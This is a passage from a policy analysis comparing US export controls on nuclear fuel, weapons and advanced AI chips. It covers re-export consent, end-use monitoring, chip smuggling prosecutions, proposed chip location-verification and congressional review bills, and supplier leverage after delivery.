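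The clause came from the Diffusion Rule and covers the unpublished weights of models trained with around 10²⁶ operations or more. That threshold is high, but a Gulf buyer could reach it. At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip, the 35,000 chips that Commerce allowed G42 to buy in 2025 could train such a model in about 33 days.

The clause was still in the regulations in August 2026, but it seems to have little force because BIS has said it is not enforcing the Diffusion Rule's new requirements. According to Morgan Lewis, a senior Commerce official told Congress in July that the administration no longer planned to replace that rule. For now, American law extends the idea of derived material to AI but apparently has no working control based on it.

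Even if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforced the clause, a developer could avoid it by publishing the model. BIS's general rules usually exempt technology from export control if someone has made it public without restriction, for instance by posting it online. The exemption makes sense for a scientific paper, but it might also let a company publish its weights without the consent it would need to send them to one foreign partner.

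A model's answers are another possible product. The scope rules do not control text or code just because a controlled chip produced it. Such a rule would be hard to justify, since it would cover a hospital's appointment letters as well as a weapon design. It would be better to control dangerous information directly, whatever machine produced it.

A compute deal could still include a consent clause covering the weights of large models, but compliance would be harder to check than under the nuclear clause. Inspectors can notice missing plutonium because a transfer reduces the country's stock, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place. The clause would have to rely on data centre controls that limit who can copy weights and record each attempt.

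### Lending a tenth to a friendly country

Suppose a government with a 123 agreement has bought 100 tonnes of reactor fuel and 40 fighters from the United States, and a local company has bought 35,000 advanced chips. A friendly country asks to borrow a tenth of each.

The government must ask for American consent before lending the ten tonnes of fuel, because the fuel would leave its control. The request goes through the Energy Department's procedure, which includes a public notice and a wait of at least 15 days. Unused fuel does not trigger the extra report to Congress. The borrower can't return the fuel in the same state after burning it, and the plutonium that forms remains subject to American consent while the borrower holds it.

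The lender would still own the four fighters, but the loan needs the President's consent because possession changes. He can't consent if the United States would refuse to sell the same aircraft to the borrower. The borrower must promise in writing not to pass the aircraft on. Congress must also get notice, since a single modern fighter costs far more than the $14 million threshold that applied to major equipment in early 2025. Congress normally has 30 days to block the loan, or 15 if the borrower is a NATO member or another close partner. Notice would not be needed if the aircraft were only going abroad temporarily for repair.

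Whether the company needs US permission to lend the 3,500 chips depends on the borrower's location and owner. If BIS enforces a licence requirement for the borrower's country, the company must apply for a licence to reexport them, because approval to receive chips in the UAE does not authorise sending them elsewhere. But BIS is not enforcing the Diffusion Rule's requirement for countries that the older controls did not cover. If the borrower is in one of those countries and no later rule applies, the company could apparently lend the chips without asking the US government, provided that the borrower has no parent company in China or another embargoed country and plans no prohibited use. A condition in the company's original licence might still forbid the loan.

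Neither government necessarily has to promise anything about the chips. A compute deal could add such promises by borrowing two terms from arms law. BIS would consent to a transfer only if it would license the same chips directly to the new country, and the new holder would have to promise in writing not to pass them on without permission.

Even those terms would cover only physical loans. The company could instead leave the chips in place and give the borrower access over a network, which is not a reexport because no chip crosses a border.

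## Checking use after delivery, and what follows a breach

A condition on lending or reselling goods does little unless the supplier detects breaches and responds to them. The United States checks on exported goods through three programmes. The Pentagon's Golden Sentry covers weapons that the government sells, and the State Department's Blue Lantern covers weapons that companies sell. BIS runs end-use checks on the goods it controls, including AI chips. All three are better at establishing where an item is than what its owner does with it.

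### How the checks work

Golden Sentry relies on American embassy staff, who also manage arms sales and deal with the host country's forces. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that these staff check most equipment lightly. According to GAO's *Excess Defense Articles* (2025), they must look at one item or group of items in each country every three months, and can do so while visiting for another reason. For example, seeing American helicopters in a hangar during a base visit can count as the quarter's check.

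Nineteen types of sensitive equipment, including certain missiles and night-vision devices, get "enhanced" monitoring. Every year, embassy staff inspect where the buyer stores these items and count each one by serial number. In fiscal year 2020, the programme made more than 2,000 security checks covering over 217,000 items, according to The National Law Review. U.S. law (*22 USC 2785*) also requires a yearly report to Congress on what the monitoring costs and how many people do it.

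The yearly count works in peacetime but tends to fail in war, when weapons move quickly and inspectors can't follow them. By June 2023 the Pentagon had not properly tracked more than $1 billion of the $1.7 billion in specially monitored weapons it had sent to Ukraine, according to Breaking Defense (2024). Tracking there improved markedly after the United States added staff and checks, according to The Intercept (2025). In Israel, the share of specially monitored items for which the Pentagon had records fell from 69 percent before the war in Gaza to 44 percent in November 2024, according to Noury (2025). A weapon missing from the records may still be where it should be, but the supplier can't show that it is.

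Under Blue Lantern, officials check the foreign companies and customers named in arms export licences, before or after approval. According to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the State Department began more than 390 checks in 82 countries in fiscal year 2025 and closed more than 350. Of those closed, 27 percent were unfavourable. The most common reason was a refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases. In nine cases officials couldn't confirm that the foreign company existed.

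The department uses a watch list of about 295,000 names to flag possible cases, so it checks where it already expects trouble, and these figures don't show that a quarter of all American arms exports are diverted or misused. It also makes very few checks in the Gulf. North Africa and the Middle East together accounted for 5 percent of new checks, or about 20, although a third of the cases closed there were unfavourable. After an unfavourable result, officials can refuse the licence, remove a company from it or refer the case to the department's enforcement office, which the Congressional Research Service lists separately from the office that runs Blue Lantern.

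BIS made more than 1,100 end-use checks in over 50 countries in 2022, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023). These covered all the goods it controls, of which AI chips are a small part. China had scheduled no checks for more than two years when BIS announced in October 2022 that it could put a company on the Entity List if officials were unable to check it within 60 days. China allowed more than 90 checks over the next seven months or so.

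Inspectors who visit a buyer don't always check whether it is meeting the licence conditions. GAO's *Export Controls*, an audit of the years 2000 to 2002, found that Commerce did post-shipment checks on about 6 percent of the licences it approved for countries such as China, India and Russia. Nearly all those licences had conditions, but officials often didn't check them or lacked the technical training to do so, and some customers may not have known what the conditions were. The audit is old, but an AI cluster is harder to assess than most machinery of that period. And since G42's new chips no longer need a licence, an inspector at G42 may have no licence conditions to check.

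### Where a weapon is and what it does

The war in Yemen showed that counting weapons reveals little about how they are used. A coalition led by Saudi Arabia, with the UAE as a main partner, began fighting the Iran-backed Houthi movement there in 2015. Over the next several years the Pentagon administered at least $54.6 billion of military support to the two countries, mostly weapons and services they bought. Several reports described extensive harm to civilians from the two countries' attacks, but GAO's *Yemen* (2022) found that the Pentagon had reported no possible misuse of American equipment, and that the State Department couldn't show it had investigated any.

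Officials at the American military command for the region told GAO they did not know how their colleagues in Saudi Arabia and the UAE could find out whether American weapons had hit improper targets, according to WTOP (2022). The State Department disputed GAO's overall conclusion and said it had provided records of its oversight, but GAO kept its conclusion after reading them.

Golden Sentry has trouble detecting misuse because inspectors can use a serial number to confirm that a missile is still in its crate, but not to find out what the buyer hit with one it fired last month. According to Vote Smart, the Pentagon has told senators that monitoring the use of weapons in operations is "not feasible", citing the number of weapons, too few staff, lack of access to combat zones and the danger to its personnel.

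In 2023 the State Department adopted a procedure for handling reports that American weapons have harmed civilians. Officials work out whether an American weapon was involved, look for possible violations and decide on a response. The Pentagon was still reviewing its own guidance in February 2026. That month, President Trump ordered a review of the rules for enhanced monitoring, according to Defense Archives' *United States arms sales experience continued growth in Fiscal Year 2025*.

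Much of what the US government learns about breaches comes from outside its inspections. By February 2025, the Pentagon's records listed 158 possible violations of arms agreements, according to GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025). Embassy staff found many of them, but 12 came from the press or social media, and buyers reported 15. A buyer might report losing night-vision goggles, but it is less likely to report bombing the wrong target.

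### What the United States did about four breaches

| Case | Term at issue | American response | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey in Cyprus, 1974 | Use for self-defence and other agreed purposes only | Congress imposed an arms embargo | February 1975 to September 1978, with some relief from October 1975 |
| Israel in Lebanon, 1982 | Limits on the use of cluster munitions | The Reagan administration stopped supplying them | About six years |
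| Saudi Arabia and the UAE in Yemen, reported in 2019 | No transfer without American consent | An investigation, with no penalty announced | New sales continued |
| A partner that GAO does not name, since 2019 | No transfer without American consent | The State Department paused security assistance and redirected millions of dollars | Not published |

Turkey used American weapons when it invaded Cyprus. It argued that a 1960 treaty made it a guarantor of the island's constitution and gave it the right to intervene. President Gerald Ford opposed an embargo because he didn't want to lose a NATO ally on the Soviet border, but Congress imposed one anyway. In July 1975 Turkey suspended operations at American bases, including stations that monitored Soviet missile tests. President Jimmy Carter later persuaded Congress to lift the embargo, though it had not reversed the breach and Turkish troops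 were still in Cyprus.

The Israeli case was narrower. Israel had accepted special limits on using cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. After Israel invaded Lebanon, the State Department told Congress that Israel might have violated its agreement, and the Reagan administration suspended deliveries of the munitions. This penalty was much easier to keep in place than a complete embargo because it left the military relationship largely intact.

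In February 2019 CNN reported that Saudi Arabia and the UAE had passed American-made armoured vehicles and other weapons to militias in Yemen, and that some had reached the Houthis, the coalition's enemy. Three months later the Secretary of State certified an emergency so that new arms sales to the coalition's members could go ahead. In May 2020 the Pentagon notified Congress of a possible sale to the UAE of more than 4,500 used mine-resistant vehicles, the same general type as some of the vehicles in the CNN report.

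GAO's recent cases show more action but include little detail. One led to the pause in assistance. In another, the State Department confirmed that a partner had moved American fighter jets to bases the United States had not approved, and wrote to that government about it. Neither response seems to have included a ban on arms sales.

The law allows a much heavier penalty. If the President or Congress finds that a country has committed a "substantial" violation, the country can lose the right to buy American weapons until the President decides that the violation has stopped and accepts assurances that it won't recur. The President can let sales continue if stopping them would significantly harm American security, unless Congress passes a joint resolution against the buyer.

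The State Department reported three violations to Congress between January 2019 and February 2025, and judged none of them substantial. In the two most serious, an enemy armed group was driving vehicles the United States had supplied. The law requires a prompt report when a substantial violation "may have occurred", but officials told GAO they usually wait until they have confirmed one.

The department's records help explain why. GAO asked about 12 incidents and got documents on the outcome of only two. One official did not remember a reported transfer of a military vehicle to a terrorist organisation, although the case had been open for five years. While the 12 cases were under investigation, the United States approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved. Some of the allegations may have been minor or false, but the department could not show which.

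The severity of a breach doesn't explain these responses very well. The heaviest penalty came when Congress overruled a president who wanted to keep an ally. The others either targeted a single type of weapon or withheld American aid, which is easier than turning away a paying customer. Saudi Arabia and the UAE, paying customers who were fighting an Iranian-backed enemy, faced no announced penalty. Four cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that the buyer's importance to Washington matters at least as much as what it did.

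### Smuggled chips

In chip cases, the government has mostly pursued traders and companies, not allied governments. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty over exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The owner faced up to ten years in prison. Investigators had seized more than $50 million in chips and cash in the wider operation.

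A much larger case followed in March 2026, when federal prosecutors charged three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro over a scheme involving about $2.5 billion of servers. Prosecutors alleged that many of the servers had gone to China and that the defendants had misled inspectors. If so, inspectors checked on the servers and still missed the diversion, which is a bigger problem than too few inspections.

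Lawmakers have also raised concerns about Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). These concerns are not proof of smuggling, and court cases are a poor guide to the total scale of smuggling because they cover only the people who were caught.

The punishments for smuggling are harsher than anything in the recent arms cases, but government policy has been less consistent. On the day the Justice Department announced the Texas case, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China. Smuggling them was still a crime, but it is harder to convince a foreign government that a chip must never reach China when Washington is willing to license its sale there.

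### The Chip Security Act

By November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defence authorisation bill included the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said he would work to keep the Senate's chip provisions in the final text. The Trump administration had discussed the provisions with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

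The draft allows location checks through data centre inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These checks vary a lot in strength. A statement from the owner is no better than the self-reporting that Golden Sentry accepts in war zones. An inspection confirms the chips' location only on the day of the visit, whereas a signal from the chip can be repeated every hour.

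Timing a chip's reply to a trusted server can show how far away the chip could be. The server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that its owner can't copy. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Abu Dhabi within ten milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip look farther away, but can't make it look closer. The test would rule out China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, but ruling out Iran, just across the Gulf, would require a stricter time limit or several servers.

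In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, replied in November that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. He said they had never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account.

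Nvidia's actions since then support Foster's basic point. On 30 November the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying which chips they have and where, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. It also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is about as many as the first phase of the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi was to hold.

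The technology exists in some form, but it can still fairly be called untested against an owner determined to cheat. A cloud company that wants to stay on good terms with Nvidia has good reason to keep the software running, while a smuggler would switch it off. If a chip stops reporting, that should prompt a visit, and someone must have the authority and staff to make it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the new rules or what penalties it will impose.

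Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, makes a different objection in Townhall. In 1998 he voted for a law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and Congress took nearly 15 years to correct it because officials couldn't change a statute themselves. He would rather focus on banned buyers and the middlemen who supply them. His warning is a good one about rules that name a particular technology, but it has less force against a bill that lets officials choose among several methods. Investigators would also find the middlemen sooner if they knew when a chip had moved.

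### Finding breaches and punishing them

The weakest part of enforcing conditions on arms transfers is usually the supplier's willingness to punish a breach. Everyone could see Turkish troops in Cyprus, and the State Department already knew about most of the 158 incidents in the Pentagon's records. Better counting would help with missing missiles, but it would not have made the US government more willing to penalise Saudi Arabia.

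Detection is the weakest part of enforcement against chip smuggling. Prosecutors have shown they will pursue the people involved, who have little political support in Washington, but they first have to learn that chips are missing. No public programme counts exported AI chips every year by serial number, as Golden Sentry does for certain missiles. Location verification could fill much of that gap at lower cost than sending an officer to every server room.

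It would not show what a chip was doing, and journalists could not photograph a cluster's misuse as they can a bomb crater. But a cluster's operator can record every customer and every job, while an air force would probably not let its supplier record its missions. Misuse could therefore be easier to prove with chips than with bombs, provided that someone other than the buyer can read the records.

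If the offender were a large Gulf company instead of a smuggler, punishing it would probably be as awkward as punishing an arms customer. The Commerce Department licensed chips for G42, and later dropped the licence requirement, years after American intelligence agencies reportedly learned of its dealings with Huawei. Officials had information about the company's past, though they may have had good reasons to believe it had changed.

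One remedy is to set the penalty before anyone knows who it will apply to. BIS got its inspectors back into China by announcing a deadline and a consequence for missing it. A compute deal could likewise pause deliveries automatically if a data centre refused an inspection or couldn't account for its chips within 60 days. Washington could still waive the pause for a favoured partner, but it would have to do so openly.

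## The power of Congress to stop a sale

Congress can object to a large arms sale before any goods leave the country, whereas automatic penalties apply only after a breach. The Arms Export Control Act requires the President to notify Congress of such sales and then wait. The Atomic Energy Act has a similar procedure for nuclear agreements, and in 2026 lawmakers tried to create one for AI chips.

### Notice of an arms sale

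Section 36 of the Arms Export Control Act applies to sales above certain values. As of August 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2024), the President had to notify Congress 30 days before the government offered a foreign buyer a contract worth at least:

- $14 million for major equipment, such as aircraft and missiles.
- $50 million for other weapons and services.
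- $200 million for design and construction.

For NATO members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand, the wait was 15 days and the thresholds were $25 million, $100 million and $300 million. Similar rules applied when the State Department licensed a company's sale.

Congress set the $14 million and $50 million thresholds in 1981, and inflation has since brought many smaller sales under review. In April 2025 President Trump told officials to propose higher thresholds to Congress. A sale as large as the Gulf chip deals would still exceed them after a modest increase. Even at $30,000 each, the 35,000 chips that Commerce allowed G42 to buy would cost more than $1 billion.

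Under a process called tiered review, the State Department usually tells the Senate Foreign Relations and House Foreign Affairs committees about a planned sale 20 to 40 days before it sends the formal notice. Committee leaders can ask questions in private or place a "hold" on the sale. The department generally doesn't send the formal notice while a hold is in place, but no law stops it from doing so.

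The President can also skip the waiting period by certifying that an emergency requires the sale. The Trump administration did this in 2019 for sales to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Jordan, and the Biden administration did it for Ukraine in 2022 and 2024 and for Israel in 2023.

### Why blocking a sale takes two-thirds of both houses

Until 1983, Congress could block an arms sale with a concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house and does not go to the President. The Supreme Court ended that with *INS v. Chadha*. Immigration officials had decided not to deport Jagdish Rai Chadha, a Kenyan-born student who had overstayed his visa, and the House had voted to overrule them. The Court held that Congress can change someone's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the President, who may veto it.

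The House had acted alone in Chadha's case, but the Court's reasoning also applied to resolutions that both houses passed without sending them to the President. In 1986 Congress therefore changed the arms law to require a joint resolution to block a sale, which the President can veto.

A President who has just proposed a sale will almost certainly veto a resolution against it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house. If everyone votes, an override needs 290 representatives and 67 senators, so the sale can go ahead if only 34 senators side with the President.

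The Senate's rules make it easy to force a vote on a resolution to block a sale. If the Foreign Relations Committee does not act on the resolution within ten days, a senator can move to take it from the committee. Debate on the resolution is limited to ten hours, which rules out a filibuster. The arms law gives the House no equivalent procedure, so its Foreign Affairs Committee can prevent a vote by not acting on the resolution.

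### How the votes have gone

| Year | Sale | House vote to block | Senate vote to block | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Radar aircraft and fighter equipment for Saudi Arabia | 301–111 | 48–52 | The Senate allowed the sale |
| 1986 | Missiles for Saudi Arabia | 356–62 | 73–22 | President Reagan vetoed the resolution; the Senate failed to override him, 66–34 |
| 2019 | Weapons for Saudi Arabia and the UAE | Passed three resolutions | Passed the same three | President Trump vetoed all three; no attempt to override him got more than 46 votes in the Senate |
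| 2020 | F-35s, drones and munitions for the UAE | No vote | 46–50 and 47–49 | The Senate allowed the package |

As of August 2024, Congress had never blocked an arms sale through a resolution of disapproval, although the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* on these resolutions counts 274 introduced since 1974.

Without the *Chadha* ruling, Congress would probably have blocked the 1986 sale. Both houses had voted against it by large majorities, which would have been enough under the old procedure. The 2019 resolutions would also have been enough. Some members may vote more freely against a sale when they expect the President to win anyway, so these majorities could overstate how many would have voted the same way if their votes could have stopped the sale.

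The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 elections does little to change this. They will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If every member voted, they would still need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override a veto.

### What the threat of a vote can change

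Congress has had more success in changing sales than in stopping them. In 1981, to win over the Senate, Reagan promised in writing that before delivering the radar aircraft he would certify that Saudi Arabia had agreed to protect the aircraft's technology and not to share their data without American consent. Congress later wrote that promise into law. In 1986 Reagan removed shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the Saudi package before the Senate voted on his veto. He won by a single vote, so he might have lost the sale if he had kept the missiles in.

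A hold can have a similar effect without any public vote, as in Turkey's recent purchase of F-16s. Senator Ben Cardin, then chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, said he had made his approval depend on Turkey accepting Sweden into NATO. The State Department sent Congress the formal notice of the sale in January 2024, once Turkey had done so.

The Congressional Research Service concludes that strong opposition in Congress has affected the timing and composition of some sales and may have dissuaded presidents from proposing others. Outsiders can't easily measure how often this happens, because the discussions are confidential and Congress never votes on a sale that a president doesn't propose. The State Department might also have dropped some sales for its own reasons.

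A hold works only as long as the administration respects it. Senator Robert Menendez held up precision-guided munitions for Saudi Arabia and the UAE for nearly a year over the war in Yemen, until the administration used an emergency certification in 2019 to go ahead. The hold did not get the two governments to change how they fought.

### The 90-day review of nuclear agreements

Congress has longer to consider a 123 agreement than an arms sale. The President first consults the foreign affairs committees for at least 30 days, and then a 60-day review follows. These are days of "continuous session", so the count stops during long adjournments. The review of the Saudi agreement was due to last 112 calendar days. The arms review continues through a recess, so an administration can send a notice just before one begins.

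The longer period makes sense because a single agreement can lead to decades of exports. But after *Chadha*, Congress also needs a joint resolution to block an ordinary 123 agreement, which the President can veto. If the President has exempted an agreement from one of the nine required terms, however, Congress must vote to approve it, so a majority in either house can stop it.

Congress has also attached conditions to an agreement. When Reagan submitted an agreement with China in 1985, lawmakers approved it but barred nuclear exports until the President certified, among other things, that China was not helping other countries build nuclear weapons. No President made the certification until 1998. Reagan signed the resolution that set these conditions because he wanted the agreement, so Congress delayed the exports for 12 years without having to override a veto.

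### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review chip exports under a procedure modelled on the one for arms sales. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025, ten days after Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. His committee approved the bill in January 2026.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) covers data-centre chips that exceed certain limits on computing power or data transfer speed. It names China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro as countries of concern. Its review also applies to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those countries, even if the chips go somewhere else.

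At least 30 days before approving a licence for such a buyer, BIS would have to send Congress the application, with the number of chips, the end user and the licence conditions. It would also have to certify that:

- Enforceable measures will keep the buyer from supporting the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern.
- The sale will not make chips harder for American customers to get.
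- The sale will not reduce America's lead in total computing power over the buyer's country.

Congress could then block the licence with a joint resolution, using the Senate's fast procedure for arms sales. The President could veto the resolution, so in practice Congress would need a two-thirds majority to stop a chip sale, as it does for an arms sale.

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren introduced in April, relies less on a vote in Congress to stop a sale. It keeps the notice and the waiting period, which it extends to 60 days over the summer, but omits the special procedure for a joint resolution. It also bans the most powerful chips outright for countries of concern.

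The Senate ban depends mainly on a chip's "total processing performance", roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The limit is 21,000 for older chips. The H200 scores about 15,800 based on Nvidia's published figures, so Commerce could still license it, subject to the 30-day wait. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the limit is 4,800, less than a third of the H200's score. China could therefore still buy an H200 but not some much weaker new chips. The lower limit would stop chipmakers from designing new products to fit just under the higher one.

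A ban would give Congress far more control over sales of the most powerful chips than the arms procedure does. The President would need a new law to allow a sale, so a majority in either house could block it. Under the House bill, by contrast, Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale that the President wants.

### The fight over the bill

Supporters describe the bill as an extension of established practice. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the think tank FDD, wrote that the bill would apply "the same oversight process used since 1976 for arms sales". Advance notice would be valuable even if Congress did not vote to block a sale. Lau and colleagues report that records Mast released in November 2026 show Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. Under his bill, Congress would have received the details of each licence before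 Commerce granted it.

Opponents argued that the bill would take power from Trump. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, endorsed a post making that accusation, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Laura Loomer, a conservative activist, said the bill would give Congress a veto and that Democrats could use it to approve chip sales to China. The bill would not allow that, because Congress could block a licence but not grant one. Mast dismissed the criticism as Nvidia's "lobbying talking points".

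Nvidia and AMD objected mainly on commercial grounds. In September 2026 they were pressing the administration to have the restrictions removed from the defence bill, according to a Politico report cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. They argued that overly broad limits could speed up China's development of its own chips and cost American companies access to the Chinese market. That is a reasonable objection to a ban, but it applies less to a 30-day notice, which delays a sale without prohibiting it.

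Banks got his bill into the Senate's version of the annual defence authorisation bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The Korea Times reported that by November the White House had contributed provisions on Chinese access to American chips in overseas data centres but had not endorsed the bill. Under a revised draft that lawmakers were passing around, China could never buy the most advanced chips or use them over a network. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, had joined Jeffries in supporting chip restrictions in the final defence bill.

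Congress could avoid a veto by attaching chip measures to the defence bill. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects Trump to sign almost anything attached to the bill because he wants more military spending and money for the war with Iran. In the same article, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gives up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the chip measures will pass.

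A provision in the Senate's defence bill may still be dropped before the bill becomes law. In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, an earlier chip bill from Banks and Warren, but negotiators removed it from that year's defence bill amid White House opposition. In early December 2026 there was still no final version of the new defence bill, so it was unclear whether it would include the OVERWATCH Act.

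### Sales to friends

The comparison with arms sales overlooks an important difference in who the buyers are. Section 36 applies to America's customers, including its closest allies, and every sale in the table above was to a Gulf partner. The OVERWATCH review would instead apply to adversaries and the companies they control. Under either published version of the bill, it would cover a Chinese company's subsidiary in Abu Dhabi but not G42. Congress would have received no notice of the licences that Commerce granted to G42 and Humain in November 2025.

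Both versions would loosen controls for partners by exempting "trusted" American companies from the main chip licence requirements in most countries, provided the companies kept ownership and control of the chips. A trusted company would have to meet security standards, pass or attest to an annual audit, and keep at least half its computing power in the United States. Microsoft could probably qualify and then send its own chips to Abu Dhabi without a licence. If G42 moved its headquarters to the United States but left most of its chips in the Gulf, it would fail the computing-power requirement.

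The bill's supporters intend it to treat sales to allies differently from sales to adversaries. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praised it for "pairing congressional oversight with faster exports to trusted allies" in a statement published with the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. Members of Congress could not usefully study every shipment of servers to Europe or Japan, and a direct sale to the Chinese army is more dangerous than a sale to Microsoft.

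But the terms on which a partner receives chips can also deserve review. The July 2026 rule for the UAE resembles a 123 agreement more than a single arms sale, because it allows an open-ended series of exports. Congress did not vote on it. Lawmakers could try to overturn it with a resolution under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, but the President could veto that resolution too.

The rule for exempted nuclear agreements would be a better model. Commerce could keep licensing individual shipments to partners, but would need Congress to vote its approval before freeing a foreign company from licensing altogether. Under that rule, the administration would have had to explain to Congress why G42 no longer needed licence conditions. The vote need not take long if a partner has enough support, since Congress approved India's nuclear agreement in three weeks.

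## Leverage after delivery: fuel, spare parts, software and operators

Once goods have been delivered, neither Congress nor the President can easily recover them, so the United States has to rely on supplier leverage, which is the harm a supplier can do by cutting off something the buyer still needs. This leverage depends on how soon the cutoff would hurt the buyer, whether anyone else could supply the same thing, and how much the cutoff would hurt the supplier.

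### Reactor fuel and the Tarapur cut-off

A power reactor usually needs fresh fuel every one to two years. If deliveries stop, it can keep running on the fuel already in its core, and for longer if its owner has fuel in reserve. A fuel cut-off therefore takes effect slowly, which gives the buyer time to look for another supplier.

India faced this kind of leverage at Tarapur, near Mumbai, where two American-built reactors ran on American enriched uranium under a 1963 agreement. India had promised to use no other enriched uranium there until 1993, according to a 1981 record of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of its parliament. In 1978, the US Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. In testimony to Congress that year, quoted in an NRC document, State Department official Joseph Nye said that a buyer had two years to put all its peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards if it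 wanted further supplies. India refused, arguing that a 1978 law could not change a 1963 agreement.

India asked the United States for 19.8 tonnes of fuel in September 1978 and a similar amount a year later. The Carter administration held back both requests until May 1980, then decided to license them although India had accepted no new safeguards. By then, withholding the fuel conflicted with other US aims. A State Department official explained that the United States wanted closer ties with India because of the conflicts in Afghanistan and Iran, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *India pleased with plans by US to sell it uranium* (1980).

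Only one of the two shipments arrived, and the dispute resumed. In the Rajya Sabha's *Oral Answers to Questions* (1982), a member of the upper house said that Tarapur was running at 40 to 50 percent of capacity and that the prime minister expected the fuel to last until 1984. That would have been about four years after the last American delivery.

In July 1982 the United States proposed that France supply the fuel on the 1963 terms. India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told the Rajya Sabha that his government had warned Washington it would otherwise have to abrogate the agreement. Abrogation would have put the American restrictions on Tarapur's plutonium in dispute, so India had leverage of its own. French fuel arrived in May 1983.

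A French company could make fuel for Tarapur, but India still wanted American components to keep the reactors running. In August 1983, American senators responded to an urgent Indian request for these components with *Senate Resolution 198* (1983), which noted that India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The French arrangement also had an end date. Wisconsin Project's legal brief *Tarapur* urged Washington to suspend deliveries through France because it would lose that option by 1993. As the date approached, France indicated that it might continue deliveries if India signed the treaty, according to the India Environment Portal's *France stops supply of uranium*, but India did not sign.

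Fifteen years of pressure had slowed two small reactors but had not won comprehensive safeguards. Offering India fuel achieved more than denying it. In 2008 India agreed to open eight more reactors to inspectors in return for access to foreign fuel, although by then it had built the weapons that the denial was meant to discourage. By mid-2010 French and Russian fuel had helped several old Indian plants recover, and the Tarapur reactors were running at 90 and 99 percent of capacity, according to Amritt's *Nuclear treaty benefits start to flow*.

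### When the supplier also runs the reactor

Some customers depend much more heavily on Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom. In 2010 it agreed to build, own and operate four reactors at Akkuyu, on Turkey's southern coast. If Rosatom withdrew its operators, Turkey would have to shut the reactors down until it found qualified replacements, so the harm would be immediate instead of coming after the next refuelling. But Rosatom would lose its income from a plant it had paid for, and the plant would still be in Turkey.

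Fuel for a Russian-designed reactor is also harder to replace than ordinary uranium, because another company has to make assemblies that fit the reactor and prove that they are safe. Ukraine began testing American-made assemblies in its Soviet-designed reactors in 2005 but still bought some Russian fuel until 2022. Substitutes existed, but a country would have had to start looking for them years before a cut-off to have them ready in time.

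### The F-35 without a kill switch

Fighter aircraft need support far more often than reactors do. In March 2025, after the United States abruptly suspended military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, European newspapers asked whether it could also disable its allies' F-35s remotely. The Pentagon's F-35 programme office replied, "There is no kill switch," according to Breaking Defense (2025). Belgium's chief of defence said he had no indication that this was possible, and the Swiss defence ministry said Switzerland could use its weapons for its own defence without anyone's consent. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, calls the idea "a false narrative" in *About the F-35*.

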